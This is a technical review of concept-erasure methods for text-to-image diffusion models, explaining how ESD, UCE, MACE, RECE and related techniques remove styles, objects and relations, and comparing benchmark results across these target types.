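# Concept erasure in image models: how well it works on styles, entities and relations

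## What is concept erasure, and what kinds of concept is it asked to erase?

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model, or its image-generation process, so that the model no longer generates a chosen concept. This target concept may be a painter's style, a kind of object, a named person or a broad category such as nudity. Research on the technique grew rapidly in 2023, soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and modify.

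It is unclear whether concept erasure works as well on things, actions and combinations as it does on styles, and whether an edited model has lost a concept or has only stopped producing it for the usual prompts. Both answers depend on how these models turn words into a picture.

### How a text-to-image model works

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, over perhaps 50 steps. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the image, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. Developers train the network by adding random noise to real pictures and having it predict the noise they added. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so researchers measure erasure over batches of images.

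Stable Diffusion follows a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), the model does all the denoising on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The design is meant to save compute, because training the strongest models directly on pixels took hundreds of GPU days.

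The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each word or word fragment into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In Stable Diffusion this is the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors then reach the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. There, every location in the latent supplies a query vector, and every piece of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and passes to each location the weighted sum of the values:

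$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A location whose query matches the key for "dog" therefore receives mostly the "dog" value, and the picture develops accordingly at that spot.

The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers, but much of what makes a dog look like a dog comes from elsewhere in the network, including the self-attention layers. In these layers, locations in the image exchange information with each other, and the text plays no direct part. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar generated pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The cross-attention contribution depended on the word, while the self-attention layers contributed to the car's features in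 both pictures.

One more mechanism, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly dropped the condition (here, the caption) during training, so that a single network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each step of generation the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

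Here $z$ is the noisy latent, $c$ the prompt, $\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $\alpha$ the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the network's plain prediction for that prompt, and above 1 the image moves further towards the prompt than the plain prediction would take it. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). Several erasure methods reverse the sign of the same difference to push images away from a target.

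Some current models have a different layout. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the newer Flux family as combining text and image inside its transformer layers without cross-attention. But erasure research has been slow to adopt newer models. *HOSE*, a method from November 2026, still reports results on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Why edit a model instead of filtering or retraining it?

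Researchers want to erase concepts partly for legal reasons and partly to prevent harm. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that training sets scraped from the internet often contain copyrighted works and personal photos, and that models trained on them can replicate the styles of living artists. Gandikota and colleagues also cite deepfake pornography, trademarked symbols and lawsuits by artists.

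A developer could instead attach a filter that blocks unwanted pictures after generation. The first Stable Diffusion came with one, but its code was public, so users could switch the filter off. Retraining on cleaned data is harder to undo but far more expensive. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on a dataset without explicit images, and it still produced some nudity. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, and a detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the new model's pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Kumari and colleagues point out that a company could not plausibly repeat such a training run for every artist who asks to be removed.

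Editing the weights of the finished model takes little time by comparison. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) compared five erasure methods in their benchmark, *EMMA*, and recorded training times from about half a minute to a little over an hour per concept. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the edited weights. If a method changes only the sampling process, a user with the code can remove it, much as users removed the filter.

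Concept erasure starts from a concept and changes how the model behaves, whereas machine unlearning in the strict sense aims to undo the influence of particular training examples. Erasure takes this approach because nobody can list the pictures from which a model learned "nudity" or "dog".

### Four kinds of target

Targets differ in what the edit has to take away and in what it should leave standing.

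| Kind of concept | What it is | Example | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-like | A property that can spread over a whole image | The style of Van Gogh | The same scene in another manner |
| Entity | A thing or an individual | Mickey Mouse, in a picture of him eating a burger | Someone or something eating a burger |
| Relational | An action or relation between participants | A dog chasing a cat | The dog, the cat, and other ways of placing them together |
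| Combination | Several concepts whose joint meaning is the target | Boys with beer | Boys without beer, beer without boys |

The last example comes from Xie and colleagues, who use it for cases where harmless words produce a harmful picture together.

Research has concentrated on styles and objects. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the benchmark *Six-CD*, listed the targets of eleven earlier works: ten covered art styles and eight covered objects, but only three covered celebrities and two covered copyrighted characters. The list has no category for relations or combinations. The same focus persists in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026), which tests its method on ten object classes (including parachutes and garbage trucks), explicit content and five artistic styles. *GrOCE* (2025) is a rare exception. It illustrates the erasure of an action, "run", with a prompt about a little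 boy running, though this is a marginal case of a relation because the boy is the only participant.

Nudity and violence do not fit into any one row. Ren and colleagues class both as general concepts, which concern everyone, rather than specific concepts, which belong to a person or a company. Nudity is probably closest to an attribute of a human figure, although the usual detector looks for particular exposed body parts and so treats it as a set of objects. Violence covers a wider mix of concepts. Two men fighting, a prompt used in *GrOCE*, is a relation, but the "harm" category in *Six-CD* also includes bloodiness, suicide and hate. A single success rate for violence therefore averages over different kinds of concept and depends on the mix of prompts. Few researchers have reported one. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (2025)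 criticized safety tests of erasure for looking at nudity and neglecting the rest.

Style and entity are also hard to separate, because painters have favourite subjects and a model trained on their work learns the subjects along with the style. When Wei and colleagues describe Van Gogh's style without naming him, they list thick brushwork and vibrating colours, but also sunflowers, cypress trees and starry nights. Xie and colleagues give a single painting, "Van Gogh's Starry Night", as their example of a visual style. If an edited model still produces cypresses under a swirling sky, but in smooth, flat paint, whether it counts as having lost the style depends on whether the test measures what is painted or how it is painted.

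### Measuring whether the concept is gone

Most studies rely on one or both of two measurements. The more direct is a detection rate. Researchers generate a batch of images and use a separate image classifier to count how many contain the target concept. Wei and colleagues needed a different classifier for almost every kind of concept, including one for everyday objects, one for the faces of 2,300 celebrities, one for 129 styles and one for logos. A classifier can detect only the concepts on its list, and for a relation such as chasing, it would have to identify who is chasing whom.

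The alternative is the CLIP score, which needs no such list. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two vectors, and the score reflects the cosine of the angle between them. A picture of a dog should score higher with "dog" than with "teapot". Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who introduced the measure in *CLIPScore*, observed cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4 and multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch the range to roughly 0 to 1. Erasure papers often seem to multiply by 100 instead, so their scores tend to fall between 20 and 30, and a drop of ten points is large. These scores are not percentages, and *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that raw similarities like these need calibrating against human judgments before they are read as absolute scores.

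The two measurements can rank erasure methods differently. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. One method had a classifier detection rate of only 0.6% but the highest CLIP score of the seven, 24.3. Another did worse on detection rate, at 3.6%, but better on CLIP score, at 21.1.

The CLIP score is even less reliable for relations. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) found CLIP right 56% of the time on spatial relations, close to chance, and 61% of the time on verbs. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that models of this type do only slightly better than chance on Winoground, a test that pairs two pictures with two captions made of the same words in a different order. A picture of a cat chasing a dog may therefore score nearly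 as well for "a dog chasing a cat" as the correct picture would. The cause is disputed. The 2022 paper suggests that CLIP may not encode word order at all, which would also hamper any image generator that uses it as a text encoder. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) places the problem in the matching of image to text. If that is right, the score is unreliable for relations even when the generator receives the word order intact.

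Neither measurement means much without a baseline from the unedited model. Wei and colleagues score erasure as the percentage of images in which the classifier does not find the target, and they ran the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 through the same test. It scored 5.7% on named objects, since it drew nearly all of them, but 57.3% on named logos and 96.0% on celebrities who were described but not named. The high scores partly reflect what the model cannot draw and may partly reflect what the classifier fails to recognise, but the scoring method does not separate the two.

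Ren and colleagues correct for this by counting only what there was to remove:

$$p = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images that contain the target before and after the edit. The correction matters a good deal. One method in *EMMA* scores 97.9 on celebrities described in a short sentence, which looks close to perfect. But the celebrity had appeared in only 4.0% of the unedited model's images and still appears in 2.1% of the edited model's, so the method removed about half of very little. Broad categories suffer from a similar problem. Most I2P prompts rarely trigger the unwanted content even in an unedited model, and for some of the nudity prompts about 80% of the images contain no nudity to begin with. *Six-CD* therefore offers a subset of prompts that succeed at least four times in five.

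### Suppression and removal

If the unedited model drew a dog nearly every time and the edited model never does, the edit may have either suppressed the concept or removed it. Suppression means that the concept no longer appears under the tested prompts, though the model may still be able to generate it. Removal means that the model can no longer generate the concept from any input that does not itself supply it. A nearly finished picture of a dog does supply it, so a model that completes the picture has not shown that it can still generate a dog on its own.

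Lu and colleagues use the example of erasing "dog" to show that the usual test of erasure proves little. After "dog" is erased, the prompt "image of a dog" often produces a coherent picture with no dog in it. Researchers commonly count this as success because a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture from a string of random letters, which presumably corresponds to nothing it has learned. By this reasoning, an edited model that treats "dog" like a random string seems to have lost the concept.

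When asked for a dog, a model edited to erase dogs may still draw a coherent picture of something else. The coherence comes from the denoising network, which can turn noise into plausible pictures even without a usable prompt because its training included examples with no caption. We should therefore expect such a picture whether the weights can no longer produce a dog or the edit only cut the link between the word "dog" and weights that still can. Gandikota and colleagues described their edits as permanent, but a claim that a concept has been removed applies to every possible input, not just a prompt. A single dog drawn from an input that contained none would refute that claim.

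## How do erasure methods work, and what do they take a concept to be?

An erasure method needs a way to represent its target, because no part of the network is labelled "Van Gogh". Most methods use a word or phrase, while others use a set of images or a pattern of activity inside the network. Xie and colleagues point out that erasure generally assumes concepts are at least partly disentangled, meaning that a developer can change how the model handles one concept without much effect on the others. How well this assumption holds depends on the concept and on how the method represents it.

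### Training away from a phrase

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a short text description of the target. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy partly denoises an image for the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions is what the words "Van Gogh" contribute at that step. When the researchers amplified such differences and decoded them into pictures, the styles were visible.

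The trainable copy learns to make the following prediction when it receives the target prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z,c) = \epsilon(z) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the trainable copy's prediction, $\epsilon$ is the frozen copy's prediction, and $\eta$ is the strength of the edit. As before, $z$ is the noisy latent and $c$ is the prompt. This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed. The edited model should generate an image $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)/p(c \mid x)^{\eta}$, where $p$ stands for the original model's probabilities, so the more an image looks like the target, the rarer it becomes.

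A larger $\eta$ erases more and does more damage. At $\eta = 1$, ESD removed 83% of nudity and lowered classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

The result also depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. Erasing "Van Gogh" this way removed his style when the prompt named him and hardly changed other painters' styles. ESD-u changes only the other layers. It also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from images in many other artists' styles, so it is a poor choice for erasing styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and they also used it for objects.

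Later papers do not always test the same version of ESD. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes ESD-u as training only the cross-attention layers, the opposite of the original definition. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes it as training all the weights. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) trains ESD-x for 200 steps instead of 1,000, at ten times the original learning rate. These differences make ESD results hard to compare across papers.

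ESD did less well on some objects. It sometimes removed only their most distinctive parts, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes, and left a recognisable church or parachute. This may be because the word "church" adds a cross more reliably than it adds walls and a roof, which the model can also draw for many other prompts. Xie and colleagues report similar trouble with "church" for a method that edits the text encoder using four real images of the target.

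ESD steers the model away from the target concept without specifying a replacement. Concept Ablation (Kumari et al.) instead fine-tunes the model towards an anchor concept. After training, a prompt for the target should produce the kind of image that a prompt for the anchor would.

The choice of anchor affects both how well the target is erased and how much other concepts are damaged. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased one object from each of five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and tried seven anchors for each object. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, the anchors that best preserved other concepts were close relatives of the target, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer spaniel.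 The paper's method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such an anchor during training and can blend several concepts into one anchor.

### Calculating new weights directly

Gandikota and colleagues' Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns text vectors into keys and another turns them into values. UCE calculates replacements for both matrices in less than a minute.

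Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be either matrix. The columns of $X$ are the text vectors of the targets, and the columns of $A$ are the vectors of their anchors, such as "art" for a painter or the empty prompt for nudity. The columns of $P$ are the vectors of the concepts to protect. The new matrix should treat each target as the old one treated its anchor, and each protected concept as before. UCE chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

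$$\min_{W}\; \|WX - W^{\text{old}}A\|^2 + \|WP - W^{\text{old}}P\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\,(AX^{\top} + PP^{\top})\,(XX^{\top} + PP^{\top})^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the target and protected vectors together span the whole space. Some versions therefore add a third term to guarantee that an inverse exists, including the one in *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE to produce matrices with many zeros.

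A small example shows what the formula does. Suppose that text vectors had only two numbers, one for swirling brushwork and one for painting in general, and that $W^{\text{old}}$ left every vector unchanged. "Van Gogh" is $(1, 0)$ and its anchor, "art", is $(0, 1)$. "Munch", a painter who shares some of the brushwork, is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the protected list contains only "art", the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

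and if it contains both "art" and "Munch", the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.24 \\ 0.82 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Concept | Desired output | Output with "art" protected | Output with "art" and "Munch" protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| art | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Munch | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.30, 1.10) |

The first edit turns "Van Gogh" into "art" exactly, but it also removes all the brushwork from "Munch". Protecting "Munch" as well puts three constraints on a matrix that can satisfy only two, so the formula satisfies none of them fully. "Van Gogh" keeps some of its brushwork, "Munch" loses half of its own, and even "art" changes.

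The text vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so there is room for many more constraints, but not an unlimited number. When UCE erased 100 artists, the CLIP score on everyday prompts fell only from 31.3 to 30.1, but when it erased 500, the score fell to 21.1.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that this side effect follows from the overlap between concepts. If a protected concept's vector overlaps with the target's, the edit changes the protected concept's output by at least a certain fraction of the change to the target's output. This fraction grows with the overlap. In the example, the output for "Munch" moves 37% as far as the output for "Van Gogh".

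Their remedy first projects the target's vector onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts, which yields an anchor close to the target. It then allows only changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W P = 0$, so the edited layer's output for every protected concept is unchanged. The calculation takes a few seconds.

The method cannot erase a target whose vector is a weighted sum of protected vectors. In the example, "art" and "Munch" span the whole plane, so the method can make no change and Van Gogh stays.

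Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, trace the side effects to a different cause, the correction that UCE in effect adds to the old matrix. This correction changes the lengths of the matrix's columns, their directions and the angles between them. In a small experiment with the prompt "cat", halving all the weights made almost no difference to the picture. A slight rotation of the whole matrix changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the image quality. They concluded that the columns' directions encode the meaning and that the angles between columns keep the pictures coherent.

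Their method therefore multiplies the matrix by a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. To erase many targets at once, it rotates the space they span instead of matching them to anchors one by one, and it can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. But a rotation is reversible, so the edited layer still distinguishes any two concepts it distinguished before. If the target stops appearing, it must be because the rest of the network responds differently to the rotated vectors.

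### One adapter per concept

Fine-tuning works less well when there are many targets. If a developer erases 100 concepts one after another, the later edits tend to undo other things the model has learned, and if all the edits run together, they interfere with each other. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives each target its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product is a small correction to a large weight matrix.

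MACE first applies a least-squares edit, similar to UCE's, to the words around the target, because the text encoder mixes information between words. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. After the edit, if the target is "airplane" and the anchor is "sky", each neighbouring word should produce the keys and values it would have produced next to "sky".

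For each target, the original model then generates eight images, and a segmentation tool marks where the target appears in them. Training the adapters lowers the attention weights that link those areas to the target's own words. Training focuses on later denoising steps because the early ones determine little more than a rough outline. If the target is Paul Walker, for example, changing the early steps could also affect other celebrities called Paul. Finally, another least-squares calculation merges as many as 100 adapters into one set of weights.

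MACE identifies the target concept by a phrase and an area of the image. This suits an object such as a puppy, which occupies a definite area. A style can fill the whole image, so the area does little to identify it. For a relation, such as one animal chasing another, it is hard to mark an area that does not also contain the animals.

### Erasing the other inputs that lead to a concept

A phrase is rarely the only input that produces a concept. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends UCE into a repeated procedure called RECE. After each edit, RECE calculates the text vector whose output under the new matrices is closest to the target's output under the old ones, then erases that vector too. The procedure takes about three seconds in total.

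RECE also has to limit the damage from these extra edits. In the example above, the compromise matrix sends the vector $(-12.7, 13.7)$ to $(1, 0)$, the original output for "Van Gogh". This vector is almost 19 times as long as the vectors for the three concepts, so in the least-squares sum it would count about 350 times as much as any of them. RECE adds a penalty that keeps such vectors short. Without it, the edited model struggled to produce good images of unrelated things.

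*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) works in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the target and using textual inversion, which learns a new input embedding from example images, to find an embedding that brings the target back. Because so many edits damage the model, the second stage returns to the original model and erases the target once, steering away from all the embeddings found and towards a set of anchor concepts. Erasing a list of synonyms was not enough, since textual inversion could still recover a church afterwards.

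RECE and STEREO thus represent a target by several vectors instead of one. *SuMa* (2025) extends this to a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of several vectors, and maps it onto the subspace of a similar concept, for example turning garbage trucks into semi-trailer trucks. *SuMa*, which proposes a competing method, reports that STEREO lowers image quality in exchange for robustness.

### Erasing a set of images

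Gradient ascent and task vectors change the weights using images of the target. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the noise in its training images. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting the noise in images of the target. Because the error can grow without limit, the developer has to stop before the model gets worse at everything else too.

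A task vector comes from training the model on the target in the ordinary way. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, fine-tune a copy of the model to generate the target, record how the weights changed and subtract that change from the original:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \alpha\tau$$

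For a single small step of plain gradient descent, subtracting the task vector is the same as gradient ascent, because reversing a step down the slope gives a step up it. Over many steps the results differ, since the task vector comes from a run in which the model was improving at something, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move in the opposite direction.

The fine-tuning can be independent of prompts, and Pham and colleagues tested whether this made the edit less dependent on wording. They trained a toy model to draw handwritten digits from prompts made of eight numbers each. To erase the digit 0, they trained one model to draw other digits when given the prompt for 0, and subtracted a task vector for 0 from another. They then searched a grid of possible prompts, which is feasible with eight numbers but not with a real text encoder. The first model still drew zeros with high probability for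 some other prompts, while the task vector made zeros less likely across the grid.

In a full-size model, $\alpha$ is hard to choose because a large value harms everything else the model generates. Pham and colleagues searched for many embeddings that all produced the target, and used them to set $\alpha$ and to choose which weights to edit. Training images also contain more than the target. Fine-tuning on pictures of dogs chasing men would presumably also strengthen the model's ability to generate dogs, men and grass, so subtracting the resulting weight change could weaken all three.

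### Switching off internal features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, erase a concept by altering the model's activations, without using a phrase or changing the model's weights. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features, on unlabeled activations from Stable Diffusion at many denoising steps. They then compare images of the target with other images and select the features that are much more active for the target. During generation, when a selected feature becomes active, the program multiplies it by a negative number and passes the altered activations on.

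In SAeUron, a concept is a small group of autoencoder features. Researchers can inspect these features before switching them off, which is harder with a change spread over millions of weights. But the autoencoder is an add-on that users can remove. The method also depends on which concepts the autoencoder has learned to separate. If a feature responds to both dogs and running, switching it off will affect both.

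### Why a name works for Van Gogh but not for a chase

The name "Van Gogh" suits most of these methods because it is short, people rarely use it to mean anything else, and "art" is a natural anchor for it. Other words in the prompt describe the rest of the image, so if an edit makes the model treat "a village by Van Gogh" like "a village by an artist", the user still gets a village.

Suppose instead that the target is "the dog chases the man", and the model should still be able to draw dogs, men and other chases. The target is how the words combine, so erasing any one of them affects other images too. Deleting "dog" or "man" removes a participant the model should still be able to draw. Mapping "chases" to "stands beside" also affects a man chasing a dog and a police car chasing a van.

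Using the whole sentence as the target does not solve the problem. In ESD, the difference between the predictions with and without the sentence includes the dog and the man as well as the chase, so training steers the model away from all three. UCE matches the last word of a multi-word phrase, here "man", to the last word of the anchor. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so the vector for "man" carries some information about the dog and the chase, but it probably still overlaps heavily with the vector for "man" in other prompts. If so, editing one would disturb the other, according to the result that Zhang and colleagues proved.

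A carefully chosen anchor would help. If the target is "the dog chases the man" and the anchor is "the dog stands beside the man", both contain the dog and the man, so the edit would mostly change the chase. But it would still depend on the wording. It might miss "the man runs away from the dog", which describes the same scene, and it might affect "the man chases the dog", which uses the same words for a different scene. The model can tell that last sentence from the target only if its text encoder preserves who does what, and researchers disagree about whether CLIP does.

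Erasing a combination such as "boys with beer" poses a similar problem, because the model must still be able to generate boys and beer separately. COGFD is one of the few methods designed to erase combinations.

### Which models has erasure been tested on?

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. The main experiments on ESD and RECE used it, as did MACE and the task-vector study. Bui and colleagues repeated part of their study on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the damage was again mostly confined to concepts close to the target. Fewer studies use SDXL, a larger model in the same series.

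Erasure methods have to be adapted for flow-based models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Instead of predicting noise, these models predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move on its way from noise to a picture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. Later work, including *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), has applied ESD's formula to velocities, so the obstacle was ESD's original implementation rather than its underlying idea. *Haste Makes Waste?* also notes that EraseAnything, a method designed for flow-based models, showed that the adaptation needs extra care. EraseAnything combines the velocity version of ESD with a penalty on attention to the target's words.

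A comparison may also test an adapted version of a method under its original name. *Mosaic* (2026) compares itself with MACE on a diffusion transformer, the kind of network that newer models use. MACE was built for an older design, so the comparison applies its rule for merging adapters to the transformer's weights. A poor score in this test would not show that the original MACE performs poorly. The evidence on Double Projections is more direct and covers more models, since Zhang and colleagues tested it on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX.

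*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) is one of two methods from 2026 that change how flow-based models learn to erase. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own training examples and learns from another model's predictions on them. This develops an older idea, since ESD already trained a model on images it had generated itself.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimisation, training the model to produce images that a reward function scores more highly. The reward could in principle penalise any picture of a dog chasing a man, however the prompt is worded. This would require a scorer that reliably recognises who is chasing whom, and CLIP is poor at that.

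Autoregressive image models, which build a picture one piece at a time, have had less attention. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) finds that UCE can work on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. The paper rules out MACE for autoregressive models because MACE depends on the schedule of denoising steps.

Xie and colleagues consider finished edits to the text encoder the easiest to move to another model, because many image models use the same kind of encoder and a developer can often swap in the edited one. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that AdvUnlearn, another method that trains against adversarial prompts, was most robust when it edited the text encoder. But if a model has a second, unedited text encoder, the concept could still reach the model through that encoder. Cross-attention edits are harder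 to move, since a model with layers of a different shape needs a new calculation, and a SAeUron edit needs an autoencoder trained on the new model's activations.

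## How do styles, objects and named people compare when the prompt names the target?

A prompt that names the target is the easiest test of an edit, because most erasure methods change how the model responds to that name. Until 2024, though, there was little basis for comparing styles with objects even on this test. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten earlier methods and found measurements of object erasure for all ten, but measurements of style erasure for only one. For the other nine, the developers had shown sample pictures or left styles out.

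### Styles and objects in UnlearnCanvas

To compare styles and objects, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of pictures, each labelled with both its style and its object. They started with 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, including dogs, towers and sandwiches, and passed every photograph through 60 style filters from the photo-editing service Fotor. Some filters are named after painters, such as Van Gogh and Monet, and others have names like "Neon Lines" and "Rust". They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the resulting pictures until it could draw the objects in all the styles, and trained classifiers to recognise both styles and objects. They used 50 of the styles and all 20 objects as targets for erasure.

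Each test erases one target and scores the edited model in three ways. *Unlearning accuracy* is the percentage of images generated from prompts naming the target in which the classifier does not detect the target. *In-domain retention* is the percentage of images of other concepts of the same kind that the classifier still labels correctly, and *cross-domain retention* is the same percentage for concepts of the other kind. If the target is Van Gogh's style, unlearning accuracy rises when the prompt "a dog in Van Gogh style" stops producing images that look like a Van Gogh. In-domain retention falls if the model can no longer imitate Monet, and cross-domain retention falls if it can no longer draw a horse.

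The table shows results for ten methods, in percent. The first six rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The figures for MACE and RECE come from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). The last two rows come from *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026).

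| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
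| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| MACE | 54.7 | 89.9 | 98.8 | 67.7 | 98.5 | 97.4 |
| RECE | 78.4 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 84.2 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Semantic Surgery | 92.7 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| HGSS | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 95.6 |

Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods, which averaged 82% unlearning accuracy for styles and 70% for objects. Two methods account for about two thirds of this gap. Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, scored 88% on styles and 46% on objects, and SEOT, which suppresses words in the prompt, scored 57% on styles and 23% on objects. The other seven averaged only five points lower on objects than on styles. Two of them did better on objects, SalUn by less than a point and SPM, which adds small adapters to the model, by ten points.

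ESD erased both styles and objects well, but erasing objects did far more damage to other concepts. After it erased a style, the classifier still recognised 81% of images in other styles and 94% of images of objects. After it erased an object, those figures fell to 56% for other objects and 44% for styles. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the edited model for an erased object, it tended to produce pictures with no clear object. These looked like waves or foliage, and the classifier labelled them "sea" or "trees". This is not surprising, since ESD has no anchor concept to draw in place of the target. ESD also scored low on erasing "sea" because the substitute images still looked like waves. SalUn trains the model to draw a random other concept in place of the target, and its pictures kept the outline of some object and more of the requested style than ESD's did.

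Part of the damage comes from how Zhang and colleagues set up the methods in UnlearnCanvas. They used ESD-x for both styles and objects, although Gandikota and colleagues had used ESD-u for objects. For UCE, they used the next item in alphabetical order as the anchor, so "dogs" became "fishes". Bui and colleagues later found that unrelated anchors do more damage than close ones. When Sun and colleagues erased everyday objects such as cats and airplanes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE kept 98.5% of other objects, compared with 39% in UnlearnCanvas, and ESD kept 86%, compared with 56%.

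Results from 2026 show a smaller difference between the kinds of target, and sometimes a reversed one. MACE and RECE both erased objects better than styles. This fits how MACE works, since it relies on marking where the target appears in an image. Lee and colleagues' own method, which retrains only the first block of the text encoder, scored 96.2% on both styles and objects in the version that redirects each target to a broader category, such as "painting".

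In October 2026, Dai and colleagues tested HGSS, which changes the text vectors during generation and leaves the model's weights alone. Over the full set of 50 styles and 20 objects, it reached an unlearning accuracy of 95.28% on styles and 94.27% on objects. Semantic Surgery, the method it builds on, reached 92.74% and 90.16% in matching runs, so HGSS narrowed the gap between styles and objects from 2.6 points to 1.0. But HGSS preserved less of the other content when it erased an object. In-domain retention was 94.63%, compared with 98.27% for Semantic Surgery, and cross-domain retention was 95.58%, compared with 99.15%.

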